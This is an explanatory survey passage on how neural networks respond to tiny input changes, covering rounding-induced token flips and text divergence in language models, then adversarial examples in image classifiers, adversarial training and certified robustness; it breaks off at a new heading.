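In Llama, a change of size 0.1 had a larger effect in directions where the derivatives were larger, as calculus predicts. At 10⁻¹⁰, changes in sensitive, insensitive and random directions had largely similar effects. Using 16-bit or 64-bit numbers moved the boundaries between the regimes but did not remove them. This agrees with Jaca and colleagues' finding that the effect is proportional to the change until rounding error dominates.

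Islam and colleagues then increased the change in tiny steps and divided each shift in the output by the size of the step. The median result was exactly zero for both models and both sets of prompts, because most steps had no effect. The mean was between 260,000 and 8.8 million, because a few steps made the output jump.

These averages are large mainly because the steps are so small. A jump of 0.0001 after a step of 10⁻¹¹ gives a ratio of ten million. The largest total shift in the final vector ranged from 0.0001 to 0.015, while the average margins were between 0.54 and 0.98. A shift of 0.0001 would have to grow 5,400-fold between the final vector and the logits to close a margin of 0.54. In three of the four combinations of model and prompts, the reported minimum margin equaled the mean to four decimal places. In the fourth, the mean was 0.535 and the minimum was 0.504.

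Some of the paper's numerical statements are also wrong or misleading. It gives the "floating-point epsilon" as about 10⁻¹⁴, but the gap between 1 and the next larger 32-bit number is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The gaps are narrower for smaller numbers, so a change of 10⁻¹⁴ can affect only entries smaller than about 10⁻⁷. A change of 10⁻¹⁰ spread evenly over 4,096 entries is only about 1.6 × 10⁻¹² per entry, and rounding removes it from every entry larger than about 0.00003, so most of the change is lost before the network does any calculation. The paper also reports that the size of change needed to alter the output varies by "four orders of magnitude", but its figures run from 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ to 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹, a factor of four.

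Islam and colleagues adjusted the input for the prompt "The capital of France is" until the two leading tokens had almost equal logits. They tested a grid of about 200 by 200 tiny changes to that input, in steps of 10⁻¹⁰. About 16% of pairs of neighbouring cells had different leading tokens, and the two tokens' regions broke up into about 800 separate patches. For comparison, the share would be well under 1% if a single straight border divided the grid, and about half if a coin toss decided each cell.

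When the top tokens are almost exactly tied, rounding can decide the answer in a way that looks random. Islam and colleagues created the tie on purpose, so their experiment cannot show how often this happens in practice. They note that the top token would normally have a clear lead on this prompt. They also suggest that numerical instability explains why teams of AI agents often fail, but they ran no experiments with such teams.

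A further test indicates that the erratic results come from rounding in the arithmetic, and that the underlying function is much smoother than they suggest. Along the most sensitive direction, the true derivative was about 615, but a single measurement with a very small change gave more than 900. When Islam and colleagues averaged 100 measurements, each with a slightly different tiny amount of noise added, they got close to 600.

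### When a small change cannot flip the answer

A simple calculation shows which changes are certain to leave the answer as it is. Suppose that the logits have Lipschitz constant L, so that changing the input by a distance d moves the list of logits by a distance of at most L·d. Let m be the margin. For another answer to win, its logit must gain at least m on the leader's. If the logits move by a total distance r, the biggest possible gain is √2·r, which happens when the rival rises by r/√2, the leader falls by r/√2 and the others stay still. The answer is therefore safe if √2·L·d is smaller than m, or

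d < m / (√2·L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this bound to certify image classifiers. With a margin of 0.5 and L = 50, it gives a safe distance of 0.5/(50√2), or about 0.007. In a grayscale image with 256 brightness levels scaled from 0 to 1, one level is about 0.004, so the guarantee covers changing any three pixels by one level each, but not four. It holds for every change within that distance, including one chosen to cause an error.

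The bound is usually far too high, mainly because the exact value of L is impractical to calculate for large networks. Researchers normally multiply together upper limits for each layer instead. If each of 50 layers can stretch a change by a factor of at most 1.5, the product is more than 600 million. A real change would grow that much only if it reached every layer along that layer's most sensitive direction. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the directions of one layer's strongest outputs matched the next layer's most sensitive directions about as poorly as chance would predict.

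Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the gap for a small image classifier with ordinary training. Their calculated L was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. With other, smaller gaps included, the guaranteed distance was roughly 80 times shorter than the smallest change they found that flipped the answer. Part of that gap may exist because their search missed smaller changes that also flip the answer.

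A single global L also has to hold for the worst input anywhere, even if the input being studied lies in a much flatter region. A local bound only has to hold near one input. In a test on one small network, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) obtained safe distances on average 6.14 times longer with local bounds than with a simple global one. Local bounds take more computation, though, and *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that finding the exact local constant is computationally intractable.

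Standard transformer attention has no global Lipschitz constant, because its scores are products of token vectors and become more sensitive without limit as the vectors grow. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the architecture and limited the weights so that a bound would exist. Their 145-million-weight language model predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time when they kept the bound below 10, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. They had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴ to match the ordinary model.

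With a margin of 0.5, that bound guarantees safety only for changes smaller than about 10⁻²⁶⁴, which is too small to be useful. The model isn't necessarily that sensitive, though. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound had a largest internal value of 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, and so operated very far from the worst case the bound allows for.

Limiting L during training works better for small networks. Newhouse and colleagues trained two simple image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate, one with a bound on L of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,619. The first kept more of its accuracy as the researchers made larger deliberate changes to the images. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, still describes limiting L in transformers as an open research problem.

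Even a much tighter bound would be of little use for reworded questions, because replacing a word swaps one token vector for another, which is a large jump compared with the distances these methods can certify. For rounding, engineers can use a simpler test that doesn't require L. An answer cannot flip if every logit moves by less than half the margin. If rounding never moves a logit by more than 0.05 in repeated tests, a token with a margin above 0.1 is probably stable, though an untested input could produce a larger shift.

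## How does one changed token become a different answer?

A language model takes each token it chooses as input when choosing later ones, so one changed token can redirect the rest of the text. If one run begins a solution with "First" and another with "Let", the first may go on to list steps while the second defines an unknown x. Once a tiny numerical difference has changed one token, the two runs have different inputs and would compute different logits even with exact arithmetic.

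### How soon two texts part

Suppose two runs have a constant 0.1% chance of choosing differently at each token. The probability that their first n tokens are identical is then 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.7% for 5,000. Half of all pairs of runs differ within the first 693 tokens. A risk that hardly matters for a one-word answer therefore makes at least one difference almost certain in a long chain of reasoning.

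In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) measured how quickly texts diverge for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model running in the coarse BF16 format. They compared greedy decoding with speculative decoding, which saves time by guessing several tokens ahead and having the model check them all in one pass. Both methods would produce the same text in exact arithmetic, but checking several tokens together changes the rounding. Of 150 pairs of texts, 32% had diverged by token 64 and 60% by token 128. A constant risk of 0.6% per token fits these results fairly well, giving 32% and 54%. At that rate, about one pair in 400 would still match after 1,000 tokens.

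The rate varies a lot between set-ups. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) reports a similar comparison in FP16, which keeps ten binary digits after the leading one, compared with seven in BF16. Of 2,700 texts of 100 tokens generated with speculative decoding, 94% matched ordinary greedy decoding exactly, which implies a risk of diverging of about 0.06% per token.

A constant risk of divergence is only an average, because nearly all of the risk is at positions where the top two tokens are almost tied. Khan and R found first differences only where the margin was 0.375 or less, which was true of 10.9% of all positions. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, the texts diverged at 47 distinct points, where the median margin was zero, compared with 3.0 over all generated tokens.

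After one token changes, two texts can return to the same wording, although the model's inputs stay different for as long as that token remains in the context. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, two thirds of the texts that diverged from the original later shared a run of eight tokens with it. By contrast, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) bases all its measurements on the first position where two texts differ, arguing that one flipped token separates them permanently.

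### A hidden difference, then a jump

Jaca and colleagues tracked the internal states of two runs as well as their texts. They made several copies of the vectors that represent the prompt, shifted each by about 0.0004 in a random direction, and let the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B continue from each copy with greedy decoding. As the text grew, they measured the angle between the runs' final-layer vectors.

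In about 90% of the pairs, both runs chose the same tokens at first, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then the difference between those states changed the choice of one token, and the distance rose sharply until it levelled off. The other 10% followed other patterns. Some initial agreement was built into the design, because Jaca and colleagues chose shifts too small to change the first token.

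They also fitted exponential curves to the growth of the distance, but acknowledge that the fits were generally poor because of the jumps. The first-divergence time, which they use instead, varied widely from pair to pair. They also compared whole sentences instead of single tokens, using another network to turn each sentence into a vector. The distance then rose more smoothly but still had a quiet phase and a fast one.

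To find out how the hidden difference reaches later tokens, Jaca and colleagues limited how far back the model's attention could look:

- With a window of one token, each token could attend only to itself, and the runs never parted.
- With very small windows, they parted almost immediately.
- With medium-sized windows, they never parted, because identical new text filled the window and pushed the altered prompt out of it.
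- With large windows, the prompt stayed in view and the runs parted after a delay.

The runs diverged late in the text only if the altered prompt was still within the model's window. A narrow window also changes the model's behavior in other ways, so we can't infer much about normal use from the exact window sizes.

### Feeding back a blend instead of a token

Choosing a token throws away everything about the logits except which one is highest. The loop that Jones studied leaves out this step and feeds back a blend. Let x be the vector that the model reads after a fixed prompt, z(x) the logits it computes, and eₜ the vector that represents token t. The next input is

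F(x) = Σₜ pₜ(x)·eₜ, where p(x) = softmax(z(x)/T).

If the model gives "it" a probability of 60% and "there" 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "it" plus 0.4 times the vector for "there". A small change in x always changes this blend slightly, so small differences can pass from one step to the next. The derivative of F shows how much they grow:

DF(x) = (1/T) · C(x) · J(x).

Here J is the Jacobian of the network, from its input to its final internal vector. C is the covariance of the token vectors under the model's probabilities, which is large when several very different tokens have substantial probability. This form applies to models that use the same token vectors for input and output, like the smallest one Jones tested. For other models, C combines the two sets of vectors.

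If there are only two tokens, with probabilities p and 1 − p, then C is proportional to p(1 − p). When their logits differ by 1, p(1 − p)/T is about 0.0005 at temperature T = 0.1, 0.20 at T = 1 and 0.025 at T = 10. At a low temperature, one token has nearly all the probability, so the blend hardly moves. At a high temperature, dividing the logits by T shrinks any change in them. Differences grow most easily at temperatures in between. In four long scans that varied only the temperature, Jones found chaos only between about 0.6 and 1.9.

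Jones measured positive finite-time exponents in models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. In the 7- and 8-billion-weight models, the largest exponents without an added vector were 0.30 to 0.88 per step, so a difference of one millionth reaches full size in roughly 15 to 50 steps. With an added vector, 20.8% of the settings in one scan of Llama-3.3-70B were chaotic, but Jones confirmed chaos in only six of 1,024 settings for Qwen2.5-72B. Most of these exponents come from 300 steps of the loop. When Jones continued 192 apparently chaotic loops from one scan for 100,000 steps, 49 settled into a cycle, so some of the chaos was temporary.

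The exponents also explain why, in the smallest model, a new batch layout changed the text of 173 chaotic loops but only 7 periodic ones. The chaotic pairs separated near the step their exponents implied. In Llama-3.3-70B, all 24 chaotic loops separated and none of the 24 periodic ones did.

Jones does not claim that ordinary sampled generation, which feeds back whole tokens and keeps all the earlier text, is chaotic in the same sense. But the loop's short memory does not cause its chaos. Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at more than four in five of the temperatures tested when it received its last 8 or 16 blends, and at one in three when it received only the last one.

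### Is ordinary generation chaotic?

Jaca and colleagues argue that ordinary generation shows the main signs of chaos, because it is deterministic under greedy decoding, its internal states stay bounded, and nearby runs separate. They also plotted when the final-layer state came back close to an earlier one. Stretches of text often followed an earlier stretch briefly and then diverged from it, as happens in Lorenz's model of air convection. They think sensitivity appears as sudden jumps in a system with discrete states.

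A common objection is that a finite system must eventually repeat itself. This is true in principle of greedy decoding with a sliding window, because a model with 151,936 tokens and a window of 3,096 has a finite number of possible texts. But the number of possible texts has about 16,000 digits, and the repetition doesn't matter for an answer of a few thousand tokens. The logistic map on a computer is finite in the same way.

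A more serious difficulty is that, while two runs of a transformer choose the same tokens, an internal difference between them cannot keep multiplying from token to token as it does in Jones's loop. The difference can reach later tokens only through attention. Each layer's attention reads the earlier tokens' vectors from the layer below, so the difference moves up one layer each time it passes to a later token. The only way back from the top layer to the bottom is through the chosen token, which is the same in both runs. In the model that Jaca and colleagues used, the difference therefore passes through at most 28 layers, however long the text becomes.

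This suggests another explanation for the hidden phase: the difference stays roughly the same size until the text reaches a near-tie close enough for it to change the chosen token. If the initial difference were ten times smaller, exponential growth would delay the first different token by a fixed number of tokens, ln(10)/λ, whereas waiting for a near-tie would take roughly ten times as long, because near-ties a tenth the size are about a tenth as common. The shifts in the main experiments by Jaca and colleagues varied only by a factor of two, which is too little to distinguish between the two explanations.

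Number formats provide a much wider range of rounding errors, since FP32 rounds 65,536 times more finely than BF16. If differences grew by 10% per token, the finer rounding would delay the first different token by only about 116 tokens, and most long answers would still diverge. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, however, only 2.2% of a reasoning model's FP32 answers differed between set-ups, and the differences typically began much later in the text than in BF16. These results fit the near-tie explanation better, although almost no FP32 answers would have differed if the risk were strictly proportional to the rounding error.

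Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. They ran the same models in BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU. For the small model TinyLlama-1.1B, the rounding error inside the network was about equally large whether or not the two texts diverged. But the median margin was about 0.00001 where texts diverged and 5.9 at comparable points in texts that matched. When they recomputed only the final layer in FP32 for the roughly 1% of tokens with a margin below 0.001, the share of identical texts rose from 41% to 63%.

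Greedy generation is therefore sensitive to tiny changes, but the evidence suggests that occasional near-ties between the top tokens mainly cause this, rather than the steady exponential separation that chaos requires.

### Different words, same answer

Two texts can differ in many words and still have the same conclusion. The table compares how often the text changed with how often the result changed, under greedy decoding. The first two rows come from Du and colleagues, and the last two from the server-load tests by Xin and colleagues.

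| Model and task | What differed between runs | Text changed | Result changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B, school mathematics | BF16 or FP16 | 59% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, short programs | BF16 or FP16 | 73.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, school mathematics | Server load | 60% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, school mathematics | Server load | 37% | 1.2% |

The result is whether the code passed its tests for the programs, and the final number for the mathematics problems. TinyLlama is the exception, probably because it is so weak at mathematics. It solved only 2.3% of such problems in another of Du and colleagues' tests, and a model whose answers are mostly guesses can easily replace one wrong number with another.

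The stronger of two models also changed between right and wrong less often. Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 of 100 mathematics problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but 19 problems were correct in only one number format. Llama-3.2-3B solved 66% with a more suitable prompt format, and only 2% of problems were correct in just one number format. With only two models and different prompts, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of skill.

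Jones found a similar pattern with Soft Thinking, a published method in which a model reasons in blends before it writes an answer. Jones ran 96 additions of two-digit numbers, each once alone and once in a batch with three others. At one temperature, the batch layout changed 56% of the smallest model's answers, but that model had solved only 23 of the 96 problems when they ran alone. At a higher temperature, the 0.5- and 7-billion-weight models solved 90 and 96 of the problems, respectively, and the layout changed no answers.

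Ordinary greedy reasoning was also fairly stable. Changing the batch size altered 2.3% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 89% of 256 school mathematics problems. Three models trained for long reasoning were less stable when they sampled their reasoning at random, with 10% to 22% of answers changing. But all 132 changes were on problems where the model reached its token limit in at least one of two runs, and none were on the 477 problems it finished both times. A cut-off can turn a small difference in length into a missing answer. Cut-offs may not be the whole explanation, since 17% of one model's sampled answers still changed when Jones raised the limit.

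### Loops that settle into repeated text

Feeding a model its own output can also make texts more alike. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. The texts tended to alternate between two versions, although the researchers had expected the wording to become more and more varied. In one example about the filibuster in the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini switched between a version with "In this way" and "safeguard" and a version with "In this manner" and "protection".

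Wang and colleagues scored this by comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier. A score of 1 means the two were always identical, and lower scores mean more characters had changed. English sentences scored 0.60 with Llama3-70B, 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.86 with Qwen2.5-7B. The alternation continued when the researchers switched at random between four prompts, and when they switched between four models. It also appeared when models repeatedly translated a text into another language and back.

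Their explanation is that a paraphrase of a paraphrase can restore the earlier version. Over successive rounds, each new version became easier for the models to predict from the previous one, and the previous one from the new one. Each round paraphrases a whole text from a fresh prompt, so the result does not show that a single long answer will settle into a stable pattern. Wang and colleagues also did not test whether slightly different starting sentences lead to the same pair of versions.

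Jones's loop can also settle, and which text it settles into can depend on where it starts. For one setting of the smallest model, Jones proved by computer, with strict bounds on every rounding error, that two repeating texts are stable, meaning that a small enough disturbance to either one dies out. One repeats "is it", and the other repeats a blank line followed by "The existence".

### Do errors become more random with longer reasoning?

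If texts part more often as they get longer, mistakes in long answers might also vary more from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, tested this by separating consistent errors from inconsistent ones. They use a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but its answers average 10, so all of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

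They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Questions that led to longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence. Those questions are also harder, so they compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had similar accuracy, but their errors were still much less consistent. This is still a correlation, because a model may reason for longer when an attempt is already confused. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

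In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Where it rose, the larger model's total error was still lower, but its bias had fallen faster than its variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. A rise therefore doesn't mean that the larger model made more random mistakes.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable AI systems working on long tasks will fail more often by acting erratically, as in an industrial accident, than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. However, their tasks all had clear right answers, and they note that consistent errors could dominate if developers train a system towards the wrong objective.

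The variation in this study came from random sampling. Each attempt used a different seed and, for the multiple-choice questions, a different set of worked examples in the prompt. If a model's top token has a probability of 90%, sampling at T = 1 picks another token one time in ten, far more often than rounding does. The study therefore measures how much the final results vary once the texts have diverged, not how fast a tiny perturbation grows.

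Averaging o4-mini's answers from several attempts at the same question reduced this scatter. The variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, up to the 32 tested, while the bias stayed the same. This works when a model can answer the question again from the start, but not when a system has already sent an email or deleted a file.

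## How small a deliberate change can flip an answer, and can it be ruled out?

Rounding and sensor noise usually change an answer only when two options are almost tied. Someone who knows a network's weights can choose the direction of a small change to the input, and so flip answers that had a wide margin. Researchers have studied this mostly in image classifiers, where they can easily measure how far an altered picture is from the original.

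Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made the effect widely known in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a picture. For AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, the typical change was 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels. People could hardly see the difference, but the network labelled every altered photograph in the paper's illustration an ostrich. The paper called these pictures adversarial examples, and the change is now called an adversarial perturbation.

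Random changes caused far fewer errors than deliberate ones. On handwritten digits, deliberate changes with a typical size of 0.058 made one small network get every answer wrong. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%.

### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that works even for a classifier with no hidden layers. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the products:

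s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose every input changes by ε, either up or down. If each change has the same sign as its weight, every contribution raises the score, for a total increase of ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the score typically changes by only ε√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

When all the weights have the same size m, the two results are εmn and εm√n, so the chosen change moves the score √n times as far as the random one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √n is about 388. With m = 0.01 and a change of one brightness level (1/255) to each value, the chosen change moves the score by 5.9 and the random one by about 0.015. Real weights vary in size, which lowers the ratio somewhat, to about 310 if the weights are drawn from a bell curve.

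Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves the digits readable. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of the altered digits wrong. To choose the changes for a deeper network, they used the signs of the derivatives instead of the signs of the weights, and the network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Adding random noise during training hardly helped, as expected from the argument. Two networks trained that way still misclassified 86% and 90%.

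Deep networks aren't linear, though. Many use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so the function they compute is made of flat pieces joined at creases. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more creases than a path in a random direction. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear between the two pictures. The small contributions can still add up if the slope points in roughly the same direction from one piece to the next, but this is a weaker assumption than linearity.

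The vulnerability doesn't depend on training either. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies convolutional networks, the kind normally used for images, with random weights and two classes. It proves that one step along the gradient flips the answer with a probability of at least 95%. For typical inputs, the length of that step is ‖x‖/√d up to a constant factor, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and d is the number of values in it.

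A linear classifier shows where this distance comes from. If w is a random direction of length 1, the score w·x is usually around ‖x‖/√d, and moving x that far against w brings the score to zero. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. It doesn't directly apply to trained networks, because training widens the margins.

### Geometry or fragile clues?

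Some researchers attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of spaces with very many dimensions. In a high-dimensional cube, most points inside any region that fills less than half the cube lie close to its border. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examined a well-known theorem of this type. For such a region, the probability that a picture is either misclassified already or within distance ε of another label is at least

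1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If a class were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and a distance of 1 would be enough for 99.3% of its pictures. Two random pictures of 224 by 224 pixels are about 158 apart.

Real photographs are spread unevenly through the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the share of the cube that each class occupies in three image collections and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. That makes U so large that the formula gives a probability below zero, which is uninformative.

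Resolution still matters in practice. The group trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions, and the networks generally became easier to fool as resolution rose. One classifier of vegetable seeds used CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. The typical change per value that was enough to fool it on 90% of pictures fell from 0.0013 at 64 by 64 pixels to 0.0004 at 400 by 400. The total distance still roughly doubled, because the larger pictures have 39 times as many values. The group leaves open whether the data or the design of the networks makes them easier to fool at higher resolutions.

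In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of images that a network confidently classifies as, say, a cat. They adjusted random noise until the network classified it as a cat with 90% confidence, then counted the independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary classifier of small photographs, the count was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 to 20. If the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, any picture of a dog must lie close to it.

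Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer such dimensions, about 250 in the best cases. The method may create part of this correlation. The search starts from noise and stops as soon as the network's confidence is high, so if small changes are enough to reach that point, the final pictures will still be mostly noise, which varies in every direction.

The most influential alternative is that adversarial perturbations alter real clues that people don't notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that a network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, including faint ones that a tiny change can reverse. To test this, they altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that still looked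 like a dog might be labelled "cat".

A new network trained only on these seemingly mislabelled pictures correctly classified 63.3% of normal test photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The perturbations must therefore have contained information about real cats.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that there could be other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main result, with 62.0% accuracy. They then made perturbations that fooled one network but not others trained the same way, and called these "bugs", meaning weaknesses of one particular set of weights. A new network trained on those pictures reached 11.3% accuracy, hardly better than guessing.

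The bugs were less common when larger changes were allowed. When each value could change by only one brightness level, 64% of successful perturbations had little effect on the average output of four similar networks. At eight levels, the figure was 0.2%. Predictive clues therefore explain most of the larger perturbations in this experiment but not most of the smallest ones.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the clues are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether the clues are useful under other training methods. It concludes that they may be shortcuts that work for only one way of training, according to the summary in *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023).

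### Training against the worst case

The standard defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average error L small on the training pictures. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst nearby version of each picture:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is a picture, y its correct label and δ a change within the permitted size. At each training step, the program searches for the change that increases the error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture. This makes training much slower, since every step of the search needs its own pass through the network. The search can also miss the true maximum, so adversarial training doesn't guarantee that the network will resist every permitted change.

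Adversarial training helps a great deal. In Crawford and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network got 94.1% of unaltered pictures right, but only 0.7% when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255. After adversarial training, the figures were 87.8% and 61.6%.

The best results are higher. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each collection as of July 2026. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

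| Images | Largest change per value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Even the best defended model on the ImageNet leaderboard gets more than a third of pictures wrong when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to four brightness levels. The leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, and later models that nobody submitted could be better. But the accuracy figures for attacked pictures are upper limits, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, because a stronger search might find perturbations that the leaderboard's four methods missed.

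The ordinary record-holders are more accurate than the robust ones on unaltered pictures partly because they use better designs. Where Bunzel could compare models with exactly the same design, the robust ones were still less accurate, by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. It's unclear whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Ilyas and colleagues describe one artificial task in which a robust classifier has to give up accuracy, and another in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust.

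### Does scale close the gap?

Larger models and more training data improve robustness, but slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of CIFAR-10 in which accuracy on deliberately altered pictures rose with both and was projected to level off near 90%. The best measured result is 75%. The limit exists partly because some of the altered pictures also fool people.

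Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They used visible changes such as coloured masks, blur and artistic styles, which they chose without looking inside the models. The success rate of these changes was 3.2 percentage points lower for models with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower for models ten times as large. Models with more data also tended to be larger, so the 3.2-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of data.

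On their fitted line, a model trained on 22 billion pictures would be fooled about 23% of the time. Reaching 10% through data alone would take more than 10,000 times as many pictures. Yet DINOv2-G, whose developers had selected its training pictures carefully, was fooled 10.3% of the time after training on less than a hundredth of the 22 billion. The evidence is less encouraging for language models. Zimmerli and colleagues cite research in which larger models were not consistently more robust.

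### What a proof can guarantee

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated distance alters the answer for a particular input. A failed search for an adversarial perturbation doesn't prove this. There are three main ways to get a certificate.

Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier. The program adds random noise to every value of the picture, runs the network, and repeats this many times. The final answer is the class that wins most often. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning class has a probability p above one half, no change shorter than

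R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the final answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. This two-class form assumes the worst about the remaining probability, namely that all of it belongs to a single rival.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the border between two classes is flat and lies at a distance t from the picture. The noisy picture stays on the right side with probability p = Φ(t/σ), so t = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). If someone moves the picture a distance d straight towards the border, the probability becomes Φ((t − d)/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than t. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no other shape of border can make the probability fall faster.

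For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is about 1.16. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, alters each value by about three quarters of a brightness level. The leaderboard's ImageNet test allows changes of four levels on every value, a total distance of 6.1. Certifying that distance with the same noise would require p to be within 10⁻³³ of 1.

Nobody could confirm such a probability, because the program can only estimate p by sampling. If all of 100,000 noisy copies give the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9. More noise would extend the radius but would also obscure the picture.

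Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures as both correctly classified and safe from changes within a distance of 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using one large existing network to remove the noise and another to classify the picture. The two networks together had about 850 million weights. Smoothing can handle networks of this size because it only needs to run them, though it must do so thousands of times for each certified answer.

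Another approach limits the network's Lipschitz constant during training, so that a single run gives a certificate from the margin. This works for small networks, but Newhouse and colleagues' 145-million-weight language model lost almost half its accuracy under a tight limit.

Formal verification tries to prove, without changing the network, that the correct logit stays highest for every input in a given set. A quick method computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, but it doesn't account for how neurons depend on each other. Suppose x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one neuron computes x, another computes −x, and a third adds them. The sum is always zero, but the method gives bounds of −0.2 and 0.2. The bounds get looser from layer to layer until they are too loose to prove anything.

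Exact methods avoid the slack by considering each ReLU neuron's "on" and "off" states separately. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so the program has to rule out most of them without checking each one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size. Later programs combine quick bounds with exact splitting. An annual competition for them has included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, but only with very restricted changes to the input. The difficulty depends on the network's size, how it was trained and which changes are permitted.

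### Changes outside the certificate

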